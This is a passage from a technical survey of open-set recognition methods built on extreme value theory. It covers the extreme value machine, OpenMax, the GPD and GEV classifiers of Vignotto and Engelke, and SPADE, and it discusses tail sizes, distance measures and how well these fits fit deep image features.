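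Model reduction kept 25% to 29% of the training points. ImageNet has an average of about 1,200 training images per class, so the EVM stores about 300 to 350 vectors per class, where NNO stores one. The EVM could have outperformed NNO because it follows the shape of each class in much more detail, because each point has its own radius, or because the Weibull fit sets that radius well. Comparing it with NNO cannot separate these explanations. A nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects inputs beyond some distance would have been a more informative baseline.

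The test's unknown classes may have been among the 1,000 classes used to train AlexNet. If so, the network had already learned to separate them from the known classes, which would make them easier to reject than classes absent from its training data. This would help both methods, so it would affect their absolute results more than the comparison between them.

Rudd and colleagues found that Euclidean distance worked poorly on AlexNet's features, so they used cosine distance instead. One possible reason is that Euclidean distances between vectors with thousands of dimensions tend to be similar, so the nearest neighbours are hardly nearer than the rest. But cosine distance ignores the length of the feature vector, and Vaze and colleagues later found that length helps to distinguish known from unknown inputs.

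Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance also undermines the theory behind the EVM, because half the cosine distance between two points does not lead to the midpoint between them, as half the Euclidean distance does. For example, two feature vectors at a right angle have a cosine distance of 1. Half of that corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, two-thirds of the way from one vector to the other. Each vector's estimated margin therefore extends past the midpoint. The accepted region also becomes unbounded, as it does with OpenMax under cosine distance.

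### Against nearest neighbours

Koch and colleagues later included the missing baseline. They used features from EfficientNet, a newer network than AlexNet, and treated 50 CIFAR-100 classes as known and the other 50 as unknown. Training began with two classes, and each new batch of 24 images introduced one more. They compared several versions of the EVM with two nearest-neighbour classifiers, one that thresholds the distance and one that thresholds a ratio between the two most similar classes.

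Early on, every EVM version had a CCR of about 95% at an FPR of 10%. As the number of classes grew, the versions with the new reduction method clearly outperformed both the original EVM and the nearest-neighbour classifiers at FPRs of 10% and 1%. The original EVM kept losing accuracy even after the last class was added. Koch and colleagues attribute this to the greedy set cover, which is poor at finding the most important points when a class is widely spread. The new method stored only 10 vectors per class.

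At an FPR of 0.1%, all the methods performed about equally, including the nearest-neighbour classifiers, which fit no distribution. The ratio classifier also came close to the EVM on faces, except at the strictest setting. At the two looser settings on CIFAR-100, the choice of which points to keep clearly affected the results, even though the Weibull formula stayed the same.

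## Two classifiers that model distances from the test point

The extreme value machine uses the distances between known classes to decide how far each class extends. Vignotto and Engelke argue that these distances provide no information about unknown classes. In their 2018 paper, they proposed two classifiers that instead use the distances from a new input to the training data. They revised the theory and added another baseline in *Extreme value theory for anomaly detection* (2020).

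Three of their objections from the previous section concern fixable details. A location parameter would remove the fixed lower bound of zero, a GPD could replace the Weibull, and a threshold set on held-out known examples would control how many known inputs the EVM rejects.

The objection that Vignotto and Engelke consider most important is harder to fix because it concerns the EVM's basic idea. Suppose the known classes are cats, dogs and airplanes, and the airplanes lie about 40 units from the nearest animal but within a unit of each other. The half-distances are about 20, so a typical airplane might get a curve with a scale of 20 and a shape of 10. A helicopter 10 units from that airplane gets a membership probability of 0.999, although it is ten times farther away than any real airplane. The probability is this high because the curve is fitted to distances between airplanes and animals,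 which are little help in predicting where helicopters lie.

Vignotto and Engelke built a two-dimensional example of this failure. They drew 600 training points from three normal distributions, one per known class, and 800 test points from these classes and an unknown one. The unknown class was clearly separate from the known classes but closer to one of them than the other known classes were. The EVM had an AUROC of 0.853, so in about 15% of random pairs of one known and one unknown point, it scored the unknown point as more familiar. The GPD classifier reached 0.997 and the GEV classifier 0.999. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the difference. The EVM and the GPD classifier both used a tail size of 20, and other values gave similar results. One constructed example can't show how often known classes are this isolated in practice.

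### The GPD classifier

The GPD classifier treats all known classes as one. For a new point in a space with $p$ dimensions, it does the following:

1. Compute the distances to all training points and sort them, $D_{(1)} \le D_{(2)} \le \dots \le D_{(n)}$.
2. Estimate the tail's shape from the $k$ nearest points:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{D_{(i)}}{D_{(k+1)}}$$

3. Reject the new point if $p\hat\xi$ is above a threshold $s$, which is larger than −1.
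4. Otherwise, compute the radius $r = D_{(k+1)}\,k^{\hat\xi}$.
5. Reject the new point if $r$ is above a threshold $t$, and accept it if not.

The estimate in step 2 is the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is, applied to $1/D$ with the sign reversed. It tends to $-1/p$ when the new point lies inside the region that the training data occupy. The volume of a small ball grows with the $p$-th power of its radius, so if the density of the training data is continuous and positive at the new point, the chance that a training point lies within a small distance $\delta$ of it is proportional to $\delta^p$. Among the points within a distance $u$, $(D/u)^p$ is then approximately uniform between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a uniform variable has a mean of −1, so $\ln(D/u)$ has a mean of $-1/p$.

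A test point outside that region is at least some positive distance $d^*$ from every training point. As the training set grows, the $k$ nearest distances all approach $d^*$, so their ratios approach 1 and $\hat\xi$ approaches 0. Both results require $k$ to grow with the training set, but more slowly, so that $k$ divided by the training set size approaches 0.

The table gives three invented points in two dimensions, with $k = 4$.

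| New point | Five nearest distances | $p\hat\xi$ | Radius $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in a dense region | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | −1.02 | 0.49 |
| B, outside the data | 5.3, 5.6, 5.8, 5.9, 6.0 | −0.12 | 5.5 |
| C, in a sparse region | 1.5, 3.0, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 | −1.02 | 2.5 |

The shape estimate flags B but cannot distinguish C from A, because C's distances are all five times A's and the ratios are therefore the same. For this reason, the classifier also uses the radius, which estimates the size of a ball around the new point that would contain about one training point on average. A large radius means that the training data are sparse there. In this example, any threshold $t$ that rejects C also rejects B, which makes the shape test redundant. Vignotto and Engelke show that the shape estimates alone separate most unknown points in their toy example, but they don't report how well the radius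 performs alone.

Strictly speaking, the theory doesn't apply to that example. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so even the unknown points lie inside the region where $\hat\xi$ should eventually reach −1/2. Vignotto and Engelke acknowledge this and point out that with a finite sample the classes are effectively separate.

The shape estimate is also noisy. When the theory holds, $p\hat\xi$ has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.22 with 20 neighbours. In two dimensions this is small enough, since $p\hat\xi$ should be near −1 for known points and near 0 for distant ones. (A later section covers feature spaces with thousands of dimensions.)

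To choose the thresholds, Vignotto and Engelke treat each training point in turn as if it were new and compute its shape and radius from the others. To reject at most 5% of the training data, they set $s$ and $t$ so that each test rejects 2.5%. This controls the error rate on known inputs by counting training points rather than by using extreme value theory.

Treating all classes as one can cause errors if they differ in density. Members of a widely scattered class have large radii, so a single threshold $t$ may reject many of them while accepting unknown points near a compact class. In such cases, Vignotto and Engelke suggest fitting a separate GPD classifier to each class and rejecting a point only if all of them reject it. Either form of the method needs another classifier to label the inputs it accepts and must store the whole training set. Adding new examples is easy, however, because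 only the thresholds need occasional updates.

### The GEV classifier

The GEV classifier uses only the nearest neighbour. It computes the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour in the training set and fits a GEV with a negative shape parameter to the negatives of these $n$ distances. Each distance is the minimum of $n-1$ distances, so its negative is a maximum. The theorem for maxima therefore applies, and there is no tail size to choose.

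If the lower bound of the distances is zero, the fitted probability that a known point is farther than $d$ from its nearest neighbour is $e^{-(d/\lambda)^\kappa}$. The classifier rejects a new point when this probability is below a chosen level $\alpha$, or equivalently when

$$d > \lambda\,(-\ln\alpha)^{1/\kappa}.$$

With a scale of 1, a shape of 2 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is 1.73.

Vignotto and Engelke call this method heuristic. The $n$ distances are not independent, since two points that are each other's nearest neighbours contribute the same distance twice. They also come from different distributions, because points in sparse regions tend to have more distant neighbours. The pooled distances therefore follow a mixture, and a single curve fitted to them may reject a share of known inputs that differs from $\alpha$.

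The GEV classifier applies the same cut-off to every input, so it is a threshold on the nearest-neighbour distance, and its AUROC of 0.999 in the toy example is the AUROC of that distance. The fit only helps to place the cut-off. It adds little when $\alpha$ is 5% and the training set has thousands of points, because one can use the distance that 5% of training points exceed. Extrapolating from a fitted curve is useful when the desired error rate is so low that hardly any training points lie beyond the cut-off.

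### Letters and thyroid patients

Vignotto and Engelke's first test on real data used the letter data set and the same protocol as the EVM's tests, with a tail size of 75 for the EVM and 22 for the GPD classifier. The GPD classifier had the best F-measure, and the GEV classifier was competitive with the other methods. All three EVT methods beat two general-purpose outlier detectors, the one-class SVM and Isolation Forest, even though the one-class SVM was tuned with examples of unknown letters.

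The comparison with the EVM is of limited value because every method used the same threshold value, which may suit one method better than another, as in the EVM's comparison with the W-SVM. Vignotto and Engelke set this value to half the openness, which is the EVM's rule, although they criticize that rule. For the GEV and GPD classifiers, the value is the target share of known letters to reject, while for the EVM it is a cut-off on the membership probability.

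The other test used medical records with 21 features per patient. Healthy patients were the only known class, which ruled out the EVM, and patients with hypothyroidism were the unknown class. The test set had 250 patients from each class, and the remaining 6,416 healthy patients formed the training set.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPD classifier | 0.931 |
| One-class SVM | 0.912 |
| GEV classifier | 0.897 |
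| Isolation Forest | 0.760 |

With 250 patients in each group, an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.013, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The GPD classifier's result is the best from five tail sizes, ranging from 0.25% to 10% of the distances, and the one-class SVM's is the best from several settings. The GEV classifier had no settings to tune. Its AUROC of 0.897 is again the same as that of the plain nearest-neighbour distance, so any gain from the GPD classifier is at most 0.034 here. The experiment didn't include a threshold on the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, which would have shown whether that gain came from the tail model or just from using more neighbours.

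### Tuning on held-out known classes

Extreme value theory doesn't determine the tail size, so Rudd and colleagues recommend choosing the EVM's tail size and threshold by cross-class validation. This means hiding some of the known classes, training on the rest, and choosing the settings that best reject the hidden classes while still labelling the others correctly. For ImageNet, they did this in three folds on the first 50 classes.

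Vignotto and Engelke warn that validating the EVM by hiding a known class can mislead, because known classes convey no information about unknown ones. In their toy example, if the known classes are all far apart, the EVM will easily reject whichever one is hidden, even with a lenient threshold. The validation results would then look excellent, but they wouldn't show how the EVM handles an unknown class that lies much closer.

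But "no information" is too strong as a general claim. In the letter test, the unknown classes are chosen at random from the same alphabet as the known ones, so hiding a few known letters simulates them well. It would not work well for a letter classifier that later receives photographs of faces. The value of cross-class validation therefore depends on whether the hidden classes resemble the unknown inputs the classifier will receive, and one usually has to judge this without data. With deep features, fair validation would also require retraining the network without the hidden classes.

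The alternative is to tune only on known inputs. This sets the share of known inputs that the system rejects, but it doesn't determine the tail size. Vignotto and Engelke refer to standard diagnostic plots for choosing the tail size. But in the thyroid experiment they used the ROC curve on the test set, which required the sick patients' records.

### Nearest neighbours in deep features

Vignotto and Engelke did not test their classifiers on features from a neural network, and left ImageNet and CIFAR-100 for future work. The classifiers don't seem to have been widely adopted. The R-universe page for their software package, *evtclass*, lists 179 downloads and no update for six years. But later work did test closely related methods.

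Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data occupy around a point. Apart from a small difference in how neighbours are counted, it equals $-1/\hat\xi$, where $\hat\xi$ is the GPD classifier's shape estimate. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) traces LID estimators to extreme value theory. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) used LID to detect images altered to fool a network. In one illustration, an altered example had an LID of 4.36 and a normal one 1.53, which correspond to shapes of −0.23 and −0.65. The altered example's shape is closer to zero, which the GPD classifier would treat as a sign of an unknown class. However, detecting altered images of known classes is a different problem from detecting unknown classes.

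The plain distance to the $k$-th neighbour, which the thyroid test did not include, worked well on deep features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) set a cut-off on this distance to accept 95% of known inputs, without fitting a distribution. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the method wrongly accepted an average of 29% of images from five other data sets, compared with 58% for the softmax threshold.

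The nearest-neighbour method worked only when every feature vector was scaled to the same length. In an ImageNet experiment, scaling reduced the share of unknown images wrongly accepted from about 99% to 38%. Without it, known inputs can be farther from their neighbours than unknown inputs are, because their feature vectors are longer. The GPD and GEV classifiers would probably have the same problem with raw Euclidean distances.

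*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) adds an extreme value fit to this method in a system called SPADE. SPADE computes the distance from each training example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same class, and fits a GPD to the largest of these distances for each class. It then converts a new input's distance from each class into a probability of being an outlier and keeps the lowest probability. Unlike the GEV classifier, SPADE has a separate curve for each class, so it can rank inputs differently from the raw distance.

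The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet trained on ImageNet. The images in SSB-hard and NINCO resemble the known classes more closely than the images in the other three sets do.

| Unknown images | Softmax threshold | $k$-th neighbour distance | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 0.725 | 0.628 | 0.619 |
| NINCO | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| iNaturalist | 0.878 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| Textures | 0.828 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
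| OpenImages-O | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

SPADE did slightly worse than the plain distance on four of the five sets, and the softmax threshold beat both on three. Atienza and colleagues suggest that SPADE does worse because each curve relies on examples from a single class, which is one or two orders of magnitude less data than the plain distance uses.

They did find an advantage for SPADE when they discarded most of the training set. On CIFAR-100, its performance stayed stable while the plain distance performed considerably worse. This difference may depend on the choice of $k$. When Sun and colleagues kept only 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10 to match, the average share of wrongly accepted images rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

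## Whether distances in deep feature spaces meet the assumptions

Atienza and colleagues fitted a separate tail distribution to every ImageNet class, and the AUROCs stayed within 0.013 of those for the plain nearest-neighbour distance. Two possible explanations are that the fitted curves describe deep features badly and that even accurate curves would change little, and both are partly right.

### The right curve for the largest distances

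The limit theorems suggest a GPD for the largest distances from a class mean, but OpenMax fits an ordinary Weibull, which is the limit for minima. *Vocabulary-informed Zero-shot and Open-set Learning* (2023) represents each class by a prototype vector. It uses a Weibull for the smallest distances between a prototype and other classes, and a reversed Weibull for the largest distances within the class. The reversed Weibull makes sense only if the within-class distances have an upper bound.

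Cosine distance can't exceed 2, or 1 if all features are non-negative, as they are in many networks. Euclidean distance between raw feature vectors has no built-in limit. Pixel values are bounded, so a continuous network can only produce bounded features, and therefore bounded distances, for real images. But that bound may be so far above the observed distances that it has no effect on their tail. Even a relevant upper bound rules out only a positive shape parameter $\xi$, so $\xi = 0$ remains possible.

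The Weibull may still fit well in practice. If the features of a class form a Gaussian cloud, the distances to its mean have a tail with $\xi = 0$, and their excesses over a high threshold are roughly exponential. An exponential is a Weibull with shape 1, so a Weibull that starts at the threshold includes this case. The table compares four curves for the excess, all with a mean of 1.

| Curve | Share above 3 | Share above 6 |
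|---|---|---|
| GPD, $\xi = -0.2$ | 3.1% | 0 |
| Weibull, shape 1.25 | 2.7% | 0.02% |
| Exponential (in both families) | 5.0% | 0.25% |
| GPD, $\xi = 0.2$ | 6.1% | 1.0% |

In a tail of 20 training examples, a 3% share is less than one example, so the data can't show which of the first two curves is right. The two differ mainly at distances larger than any in the training data.

Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of collecting extremes in *Clustering by the Probability Distributions from Extreme Value Theory*. Their algorithm groups data around centres and models the smallest distances from each centre to members of other groups. One version divides the distances into blocks and fits a GEV to the smallest in each block, and the other fits a GPD to all distances below a cut-off. The GPD version produced better clusters. They point out that blocks waste data, because the second-smallest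 distance in one block is left out of the fit even when it is smaller than the smallest in another. Better clusters do not prove that the GPD fits the distances better, but the argument about wasted data applies equally to classes with few images.

### Independence and the influence of training

All the distances in one EVM fit start from the same training point. Because that point is fixed, the distances are still independent if the other points are independent draws. Pooling distances from many reference points, as the GEV classifier does, makes them dependent.

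OpenMax also computes each class mean from the same examples whose distances to it are then measured. Including an example in a mean of $n$ examples multiplies its distance from that mean by exactly $1 - 1/n$. The reduction is negligible for a class with 1,224 examples but is 10% for a class with ten.

A more serious problem is that the network learned its features from the training images, so new images of a class may lie farther from the class mean. A curve can fit the training distances perfectly even if the distances of new images follow a different distribution. Fitting the curve to held-out images of known classes would solve this problem, because once the network is fixed, their distances are independent draws from the same distribution as those of new images. However, holding images out leaves fewer for training.

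OpenMax also discards training examples that the network misclassifies. In the OpenMax class with 1,300 training images, this rule removes 76, nearly four times the 20 in the tail. Misclassified images plausibly lie far from the class mean, so much of the class's actual tail may be missing from the fit. *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty* (2019) applies the same rule to networks that represent each input by a probability distribution instead of a single vector.

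The draws must also come from one distribution. Hunter (2016), in *Modeling the upper tail of the distribution of facial recognition non-match scores*, fitted a GPD whose parameters could depend on the people in the two photographs. Gender, glasses and the difference in age all strongly influenced the tail. A query's scores against a whole gallery therefore mix several tails, and the highest scores may come mostly from people of the same gender and a similar age. This is evidence against identical distributions in meta-recognition, where one Weibull has to describe all of these scores.

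### Estimating a tail from 20 values

Sagar and colleagues caution that EVT may be inaccurate for very small samples, yet using 20 values per class is common. *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021), which recognizes radio transmitters, uses libMR to fit a device's curve to 20 tail distances.

Even if the tail follows a GPD exactly, 20 values are too few to estimate its shape well. The standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ values, when $\xi$ is above −0.5. With $k = 20$ and $\xi = 0$, it is 0.22, so both GPD rows in the table above are within one standard error of the exponential. Yet at a distance of 6, the share of known inputs is zero in one row and 1% in the other. Distinguishing a shape of −0.1 from zero at two standard errors would take more than 300 tail values, which is more than the total number of images in many classes.

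In the extreme case of a single observed distance, *Vocabulary-informed Zero-shot and Open-set Learning* sets the Weibull's scale to that distance and its shape to infinity. This turns the curve into a step, so the method reduces to a cut-off at that distance.

### What the smallest distances reveal about dimension

For the smallest distances, the tail's shape reflects how many dimensions the data appear to have near the input. Doubling the radius of a ball in $m$ dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^m$. If 10 training points lie within distance 1 of an input and 80 lie within distance 2, the count has grown by a factor of $2^3$, so the data look three-dimensional at that point.

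Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, extended this idea from counts to probabilities. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of the input, and $f$ the corresponding density. The intrinsic dimensionality at distance $r$ is

$$\mathrm{ID}(r) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0^+} \frac{\ln F((1+\varepsilon)r) - \ln F(r)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)} = \frac{r f(r)}{F(r)}.$$

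Its limit as $r$ shrinks to zero is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues show in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that the LID equals $-1/\xi$ when the conditions of the GPD theorem hold. Vignotto and Engelke's limit of $-1/p$ for $\xi$ applies when the data fill all $p$ dimensions of the feature space.

An LID of $m$ also means that the nearest distances follow a Weibull distribution with shape $m$. The shape that the EVM fits at each training point therefore estimates the dimension, provided that other classes extend to that point. If there is a gap between the classes, it makes the $\tau$ nearest distances similar, so the fitted shape is large whatever the dimension. The estimate also depends on the distance measure. For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so switching from Euclidean to cosine distance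 halves the Weibull's shape.

Houle's formula also measures how poorly distances discriminate. Widening the search radius by 10% takes in 21% more points in two dimensions, 6.7 times as many in 20 dimensions, and almost 14,000 times as many in 100. The nearest of 20 neighbours is typically about 22% as far away as the twentieth in two dimensions, but 86% as far in 20 dimensions and over 99% as far in 512.

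This makes the theory hard to apply to feature spaces with thousands of dimensions. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* points out that the LID estimate assumes the neighbours come from a tight neighbourhood. Suppose a million points evenly filled a ball in 2,048 dimensions. A ball around the same centre would need 99.5% of the full radius to contain 20 of them, so the 20 nearest neighbours would not come from a tight neighbourhood. The limit theorems can help only if the features lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions.

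Such a surface also causes a problem for the GPD classifier, which multiplies the estimated shape by the number of features $p$ and compares the product with the theoretical value for known inputs, about −1. With 2,048 features and a local dimension of 20, a known input has a shape of about −0.05, so the product is about −102. An unknown input far outside the data might have a shape of −0.005 and a product of −10. Both products are far below −1, so this benchmark can't separate the two inputs.

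A threshold calibrated on the training points could reject the unknown input. With 20 neighbours, the products for known inputs would scatter around −102 with a standard deviation of about 23, and a threshold of −57 would reject the unknown input along with 2.5% of the known ones. But this works only if the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is similar everywhere, and Amsaleg and colleagues' estimates of LID varied from region to region in several real data sets. A known input in a region with 50 dimensions would have a product of about −41, which is above the threshold, so the classifier would reject it.

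The standard error of an estimated dimension is about the dimension divided by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours, so using more neighbours reduces the noise. For a dimension of 20, the error is about 4.5 with 20 neighbours and 0.9 with 500, the number that *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses to illustrate the estimate. However, 500 neighbours also reach farther from the point, where the limit may no longer be a good approximation.

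### Checks of fit on image embeddings

The most detailed evidence on modern image features comes from image search. In *Web Scale on a Budget*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) wanted to predict search accuracy among 100 million irrelevant photographs (distractors) from a random 5% of them. For each query, they fitted a GPD to the roughly 200 highest similarities between the query and the sampled distractors. They then extended the curve to the correct answer's similarity to the query to estimate how many of the 100 million distractors would outrank it. This resembles meta-recognition with a much larger gallery, but it doesn't test distances to a class mean.

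The table shows their diagnostics for five networks. Similarity is the cosine, so no distractor can score above 1. The endpoint is the highest similarity the fitted curve allows.

| Network | Median $\xi$ | Fits with $\xi > 0$ | Median endpoint | Endpoint below the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | −0.14 | 10% | 0.77 | 22% |
| DINOv3-L | −0.11 | 14% | 0.75 | 31% |
| PE-core-L | −0.09 | 21% | 0.84 | 25% |
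| SigLIP-L | −0.06 | 29% | 0.86 | 22% |
| SigLIP2-L | −0.06 | 30% | 0.89 | 20% |

The negative medians agree with the bound on cosine similarity. A positive $\xi$ would contradict that bound, so Meivar and Avidan refitted the curves that had one with $\xi = 0$. Sampling error can explain only some of the positive estimates. If every DINOv2 query had a true shape of −0.14, about 1% of the estimates from 200 values would be positive by chance, but 10% were positive. With a true shape of −0.06, about 18% would be positive by chance, but 30% were. The shape therefore probably differs from query to query, although the top 200 scores may instead not yet follow a GPD.

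These shapes give a crude idea of dimension. If the distractors came arbitrarily close to the query, a shape of $\xi$ for cosine similarity would correspond to a dimension of $-2/\xi$, or about 14 to 33 here, for vectors with about 1,000 features. However, the fitted endpoints are well below 1, so the distractors don't come that close. Moving the endpoint to 1 while keeping the same rate of decline at the threshold would give higher dimensions.

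A fitted shape doesn't show whether the curve is accurate beyond the data. Meivar and Avidan could check its accuracy there because they knew the similarities of all 100 million distractors. They estimated the share of distractors that outranked each correct answer. For correct answers that few or no sampled distractors outranked, the median ratio of the estimated to the true share was between 0.9 and 1.3, depending on the network. But the correlation between the logarithms of the individual estimates and the true values was only about 0.4. The errors largely cancelled when averaged over some 6,000 correct answers, and the predicted search accuracy (mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1) was off by only 0.005. An open-set system can't average out errors this way, because it has to accept or reject each input using one or a few fitted values.

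They also compared tail families on a set of landmark photographs. The average error in predicted accuracy was 0.008 for the GPD, 0.012 for a Weibull tail with its endpoint fixed at a similarity of 1, and 0.038 for a simple count of higher-scoring distractors, which uses no tail model. Using either tail model instead of the count reduced the error more than switching between the two models did. The result doesn't justify the Weibull in OpenMax, though, because this Weibull describes values near a known bound, while OpenMax applies its curve to the largest distances.

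Dependence had little effect in this experiment. Treating the distractors as independent produced errors of at most a few percent, and predictions from three separate sets of 5 million images differed by only 0.004. Sample size mattered more. With DINOv3, the error was 0.005 for a sample of 50,000 distractors, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.15 for 5,000. The fit always used about 200 values, which is 0.4%, 2% and 4% of those samples. OpenMax uses 20 values out of 1,224, or 1.6%, which is not a very extreme tail either, though its errors may be smaller because it doesn't have to extrapolate nearly as far.

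There is less evidence for fits to individual classes. Atienza and colleagues refitted SPADE's curve for one CIFAR-100 class on smaller and smaller samples of the training set. The shape and scale parameters changed little, while the location parameter shifted, as expected, because neighbours are farther apart in smaller samples. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are correct, and the result covers only one class.

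### Classes packed tightly around their means

Some training methods pull each class together and push the classes apart. This can make distance-based rejection less reliable by widening the difference between training images and new ones. Suppose a class's training distances follow a Weibull distribution with a scale of 10, and the distances of new members are 1.5 times as large. A new member that would otherwise be at distance 10, with a fitted value of 0.63, is then at distance 15. With a shape of 2, its value rises to 0.89. With a shape of 5, which describes less spread out distances, it rises to 0.9995, and almost any cut-off would reject the input.

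Atienza and colleagues compared SPADE with CIDER, a method that trains for compact, well-separated classes and then uses nearest-neighbour distances. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIDER's AUROCs for five sets of unknown images ranged from 0.58 to 0.72, while SPADE's ranged from 0.90 to 0.94 with an ordinary ResNet. The tail fit can't explain this difference, because the plain nearest-neighbour distance did almost as well as SPADE (0.907 against 0.909 for similar unknown images, and 0.931 against 0.934 for dissimilar ones).

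The features must therefore be the cause. Atienza and colleagues suggest that packing classes tightly may make the features too sensitive to small changes in the input. CIDER's scores are surprisingly low for a method designed for this task, so its training or settings may also have lowered them.

### Accurate fits and unknown inputs

Even a perfect fit describes only known inputs. If 1% of cats lie beyond some distance, we still don't know what share of unknown inputs lie within it. Vignotto and Engelke raised this objection against the EVM, but it applies to every method that fits only known classes.

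How well a fit separates known from unknown inputs depends on the network and on the unknown inputs, as SPADE's widely varying AUROCs on ImageNet showed for the latter. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and TinyImageNet as the source of unknown images, SPADE reached an AUROC of 0.76 with VGG-16 features, 0.90 with ResNet-18 and 0.96 with a vision transformer. When the unknown images were house numbers, the transformer scored 0.82 and the ResNet 0.92, a reversal that no test of fit on the known classes could have predicted.

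### What a wrong fit can damage

If all classes share one fitted curve $F$ and $F$ is strictly increasing, replacing each distance $d$ with $F(d)$ leaves the AUROC unchanged, even if the curve fits badly.

The score cannot rank distances where the fitted curve is flat, because they all get the same value. A GPD with negative $\xi$ assigns exactly 1 to everything beyond its endpoint. In the image-search experiment, the correct answer lay beyond the endpoint for 20% to 31% of queries, so the fitted value alone could not rank those answers. A Weibull never reaches 1 in theory, but with a shape of 5 and double precision, a computer rounds it to 1 at about twice the scale. Ranking inputs by $(d/\lambda)^\kappa$ instead of $F$ avoids this rounding problem.

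Ties at the lower end can lower the AUROC more. If the curve starts at the beginning of a 20-value tail, about 98% of the class's 1,224 training examples get a score of exactly 0. If 98% of new known inputs and 30% of unknown inputs also score 0, about 29% of all known-unknown pairs are tied. If the raw distance would have ordered 70% of these tied pairs correctly, counting each tie as half correct lowers the AUROC by about 0.06.

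Using a separate curve for each class can change the order of inputs, but only between inputs whose nearest classes differ. The table shows four invented inputs, each scored by the curve of its nearest class. All the curves have a shape of 3. In the good fit, the scale is 3 for cats and 10 for dogs. In the bad fit, the scale for dogs is 4.

| Input | Nearest class | Distance | Good fit | Bad fit for dogs |
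|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cat | Cat | 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Unknown | Cat | 5 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Known dog | Dog | 8 | 0.40 | 0.9997 |
| Unknown | Dog | 14 | 0.94 | above 0.9999 |

Raw distance correctly orders three of the four pairs of a known and an unknown input, for an AUROC of 0.75. It gets one pair wrong because the known dog is farther from the dog mean than the first unknown input is from the cat mean. The good fit corrects this pair and raises the AUROC to 1, while the bad fit gives 0.75. In this example, strictly rising curves cannot give an AUROC below 0.75. They keep the order within each class, so only the two pairs that compare inputs across classes can be wrong. Both could be wrong only if the known cat scored above the first unknown input, which would reverse the order within the cat class.

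The good fit's advantage also doesn't require a Weibull. When all classes have the same shape, the order depends only on $d/\lambda$, the distance divided by the class's scale. Here the ratios are 0.67, 1.67, 0.8 and 1.4, which also give an AUROC of 1. Dividing by each class's average distance could have the same effect. The fitted shapes affect the order only when they differ between classes, and the shape is the parameter that is hard to estimate from 20 values.

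A wrong fit matters more when a system uses the value of $F$ itself. A cut-off at 0.95 may reject far more than 5% of known inputs, though choosing the cut-off on held-out known images can correct this. OpenMax multiplies each of the highest logits by 1 minus the rank-weighted value of $F$ before it applies a softmax, so the final score depends on more than distance. Even a shared curve can then change how the inputs are ranked and which labels OpenMax gives to those it accepts.

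## How the choice of tail size changes the results

The tail size determines where a fitted curve starts to rise, and therefore how many known inputs OpenMax penalizes. Published experiments have used from 2 to 33,998 tail values, and from less than 1% to more than half of the available data.

### Why the theorems do not determine the tail size

Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that extreme value theory offers no principled way to choose the tail size τ. The limit theorems require the tail to grow with the sample, but more slowly, which gives little guidance for a class with a single sample of fixed size. For example, $\sqrt{n}$ and $10\sqrt{n}$ both satisfy this condition, but for a class with $n = 1{,}224$ examples they give tail sizes of 35 and 350.

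One can calculate the best tail size if one knows how quickly the tail approaches its limit. Belzile and Davison give the formula for the Hill estimator, which the GPD classifier applies to the nearest distances. In a simple case, where the bias is proportional to the tail's share of the sample, the mean squared error of the estimated shape is about

$$\xi^2\left[\frac{1}{k} + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2\right].$$

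The first term is the variance, which falls as the tail grows, and the second is the squared bias, which rises. The constant β measures how far the distribution departs from an exact power law. The error is smallest at $k = (2n^2/\beta^2)^{1/3}$. With 1,000 observations, the best k is 126 for β = 1 and 27 for β = 10.

β is unknown, and estimating it requires choosing another tail. Belzile and Davison consider such constants extremely difficult to estimate. They also doubt that a correct threshold exists, since most distributions change gradually from their bulk to their tail.

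### Tail size as a distance threshold

In OpenMax, the tail size affects more than the accuracy of the fit. Suppose a class has $n$ training examples and the fitted curve follows the $\eta$ largest distances closely. If a share $q$ of the examples lies farther from the class mean than a new input, and the input is within the tail, its Weibull probability is about

$$F = 1 - \frac{q\,n}{\eta}.$$

An input about as far out as the tenth-farthest example gets a score of 0.5 with a tail of 20 and 0.95 with a tail of 200, even though its distance is the same.

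With a tail size of $\eta$, a cut-off $c$ on $F$ therefore rejects about $(1-c)\eta$ training examples per class. In the fox example, the unknown class scores higher than the cat class once the cat's Weibull probability reaches about 0.36. In a class with 1,224 training examples, that cut-off would reject about 13 with a tail size of 20 and about 127 with a tail size of 200.

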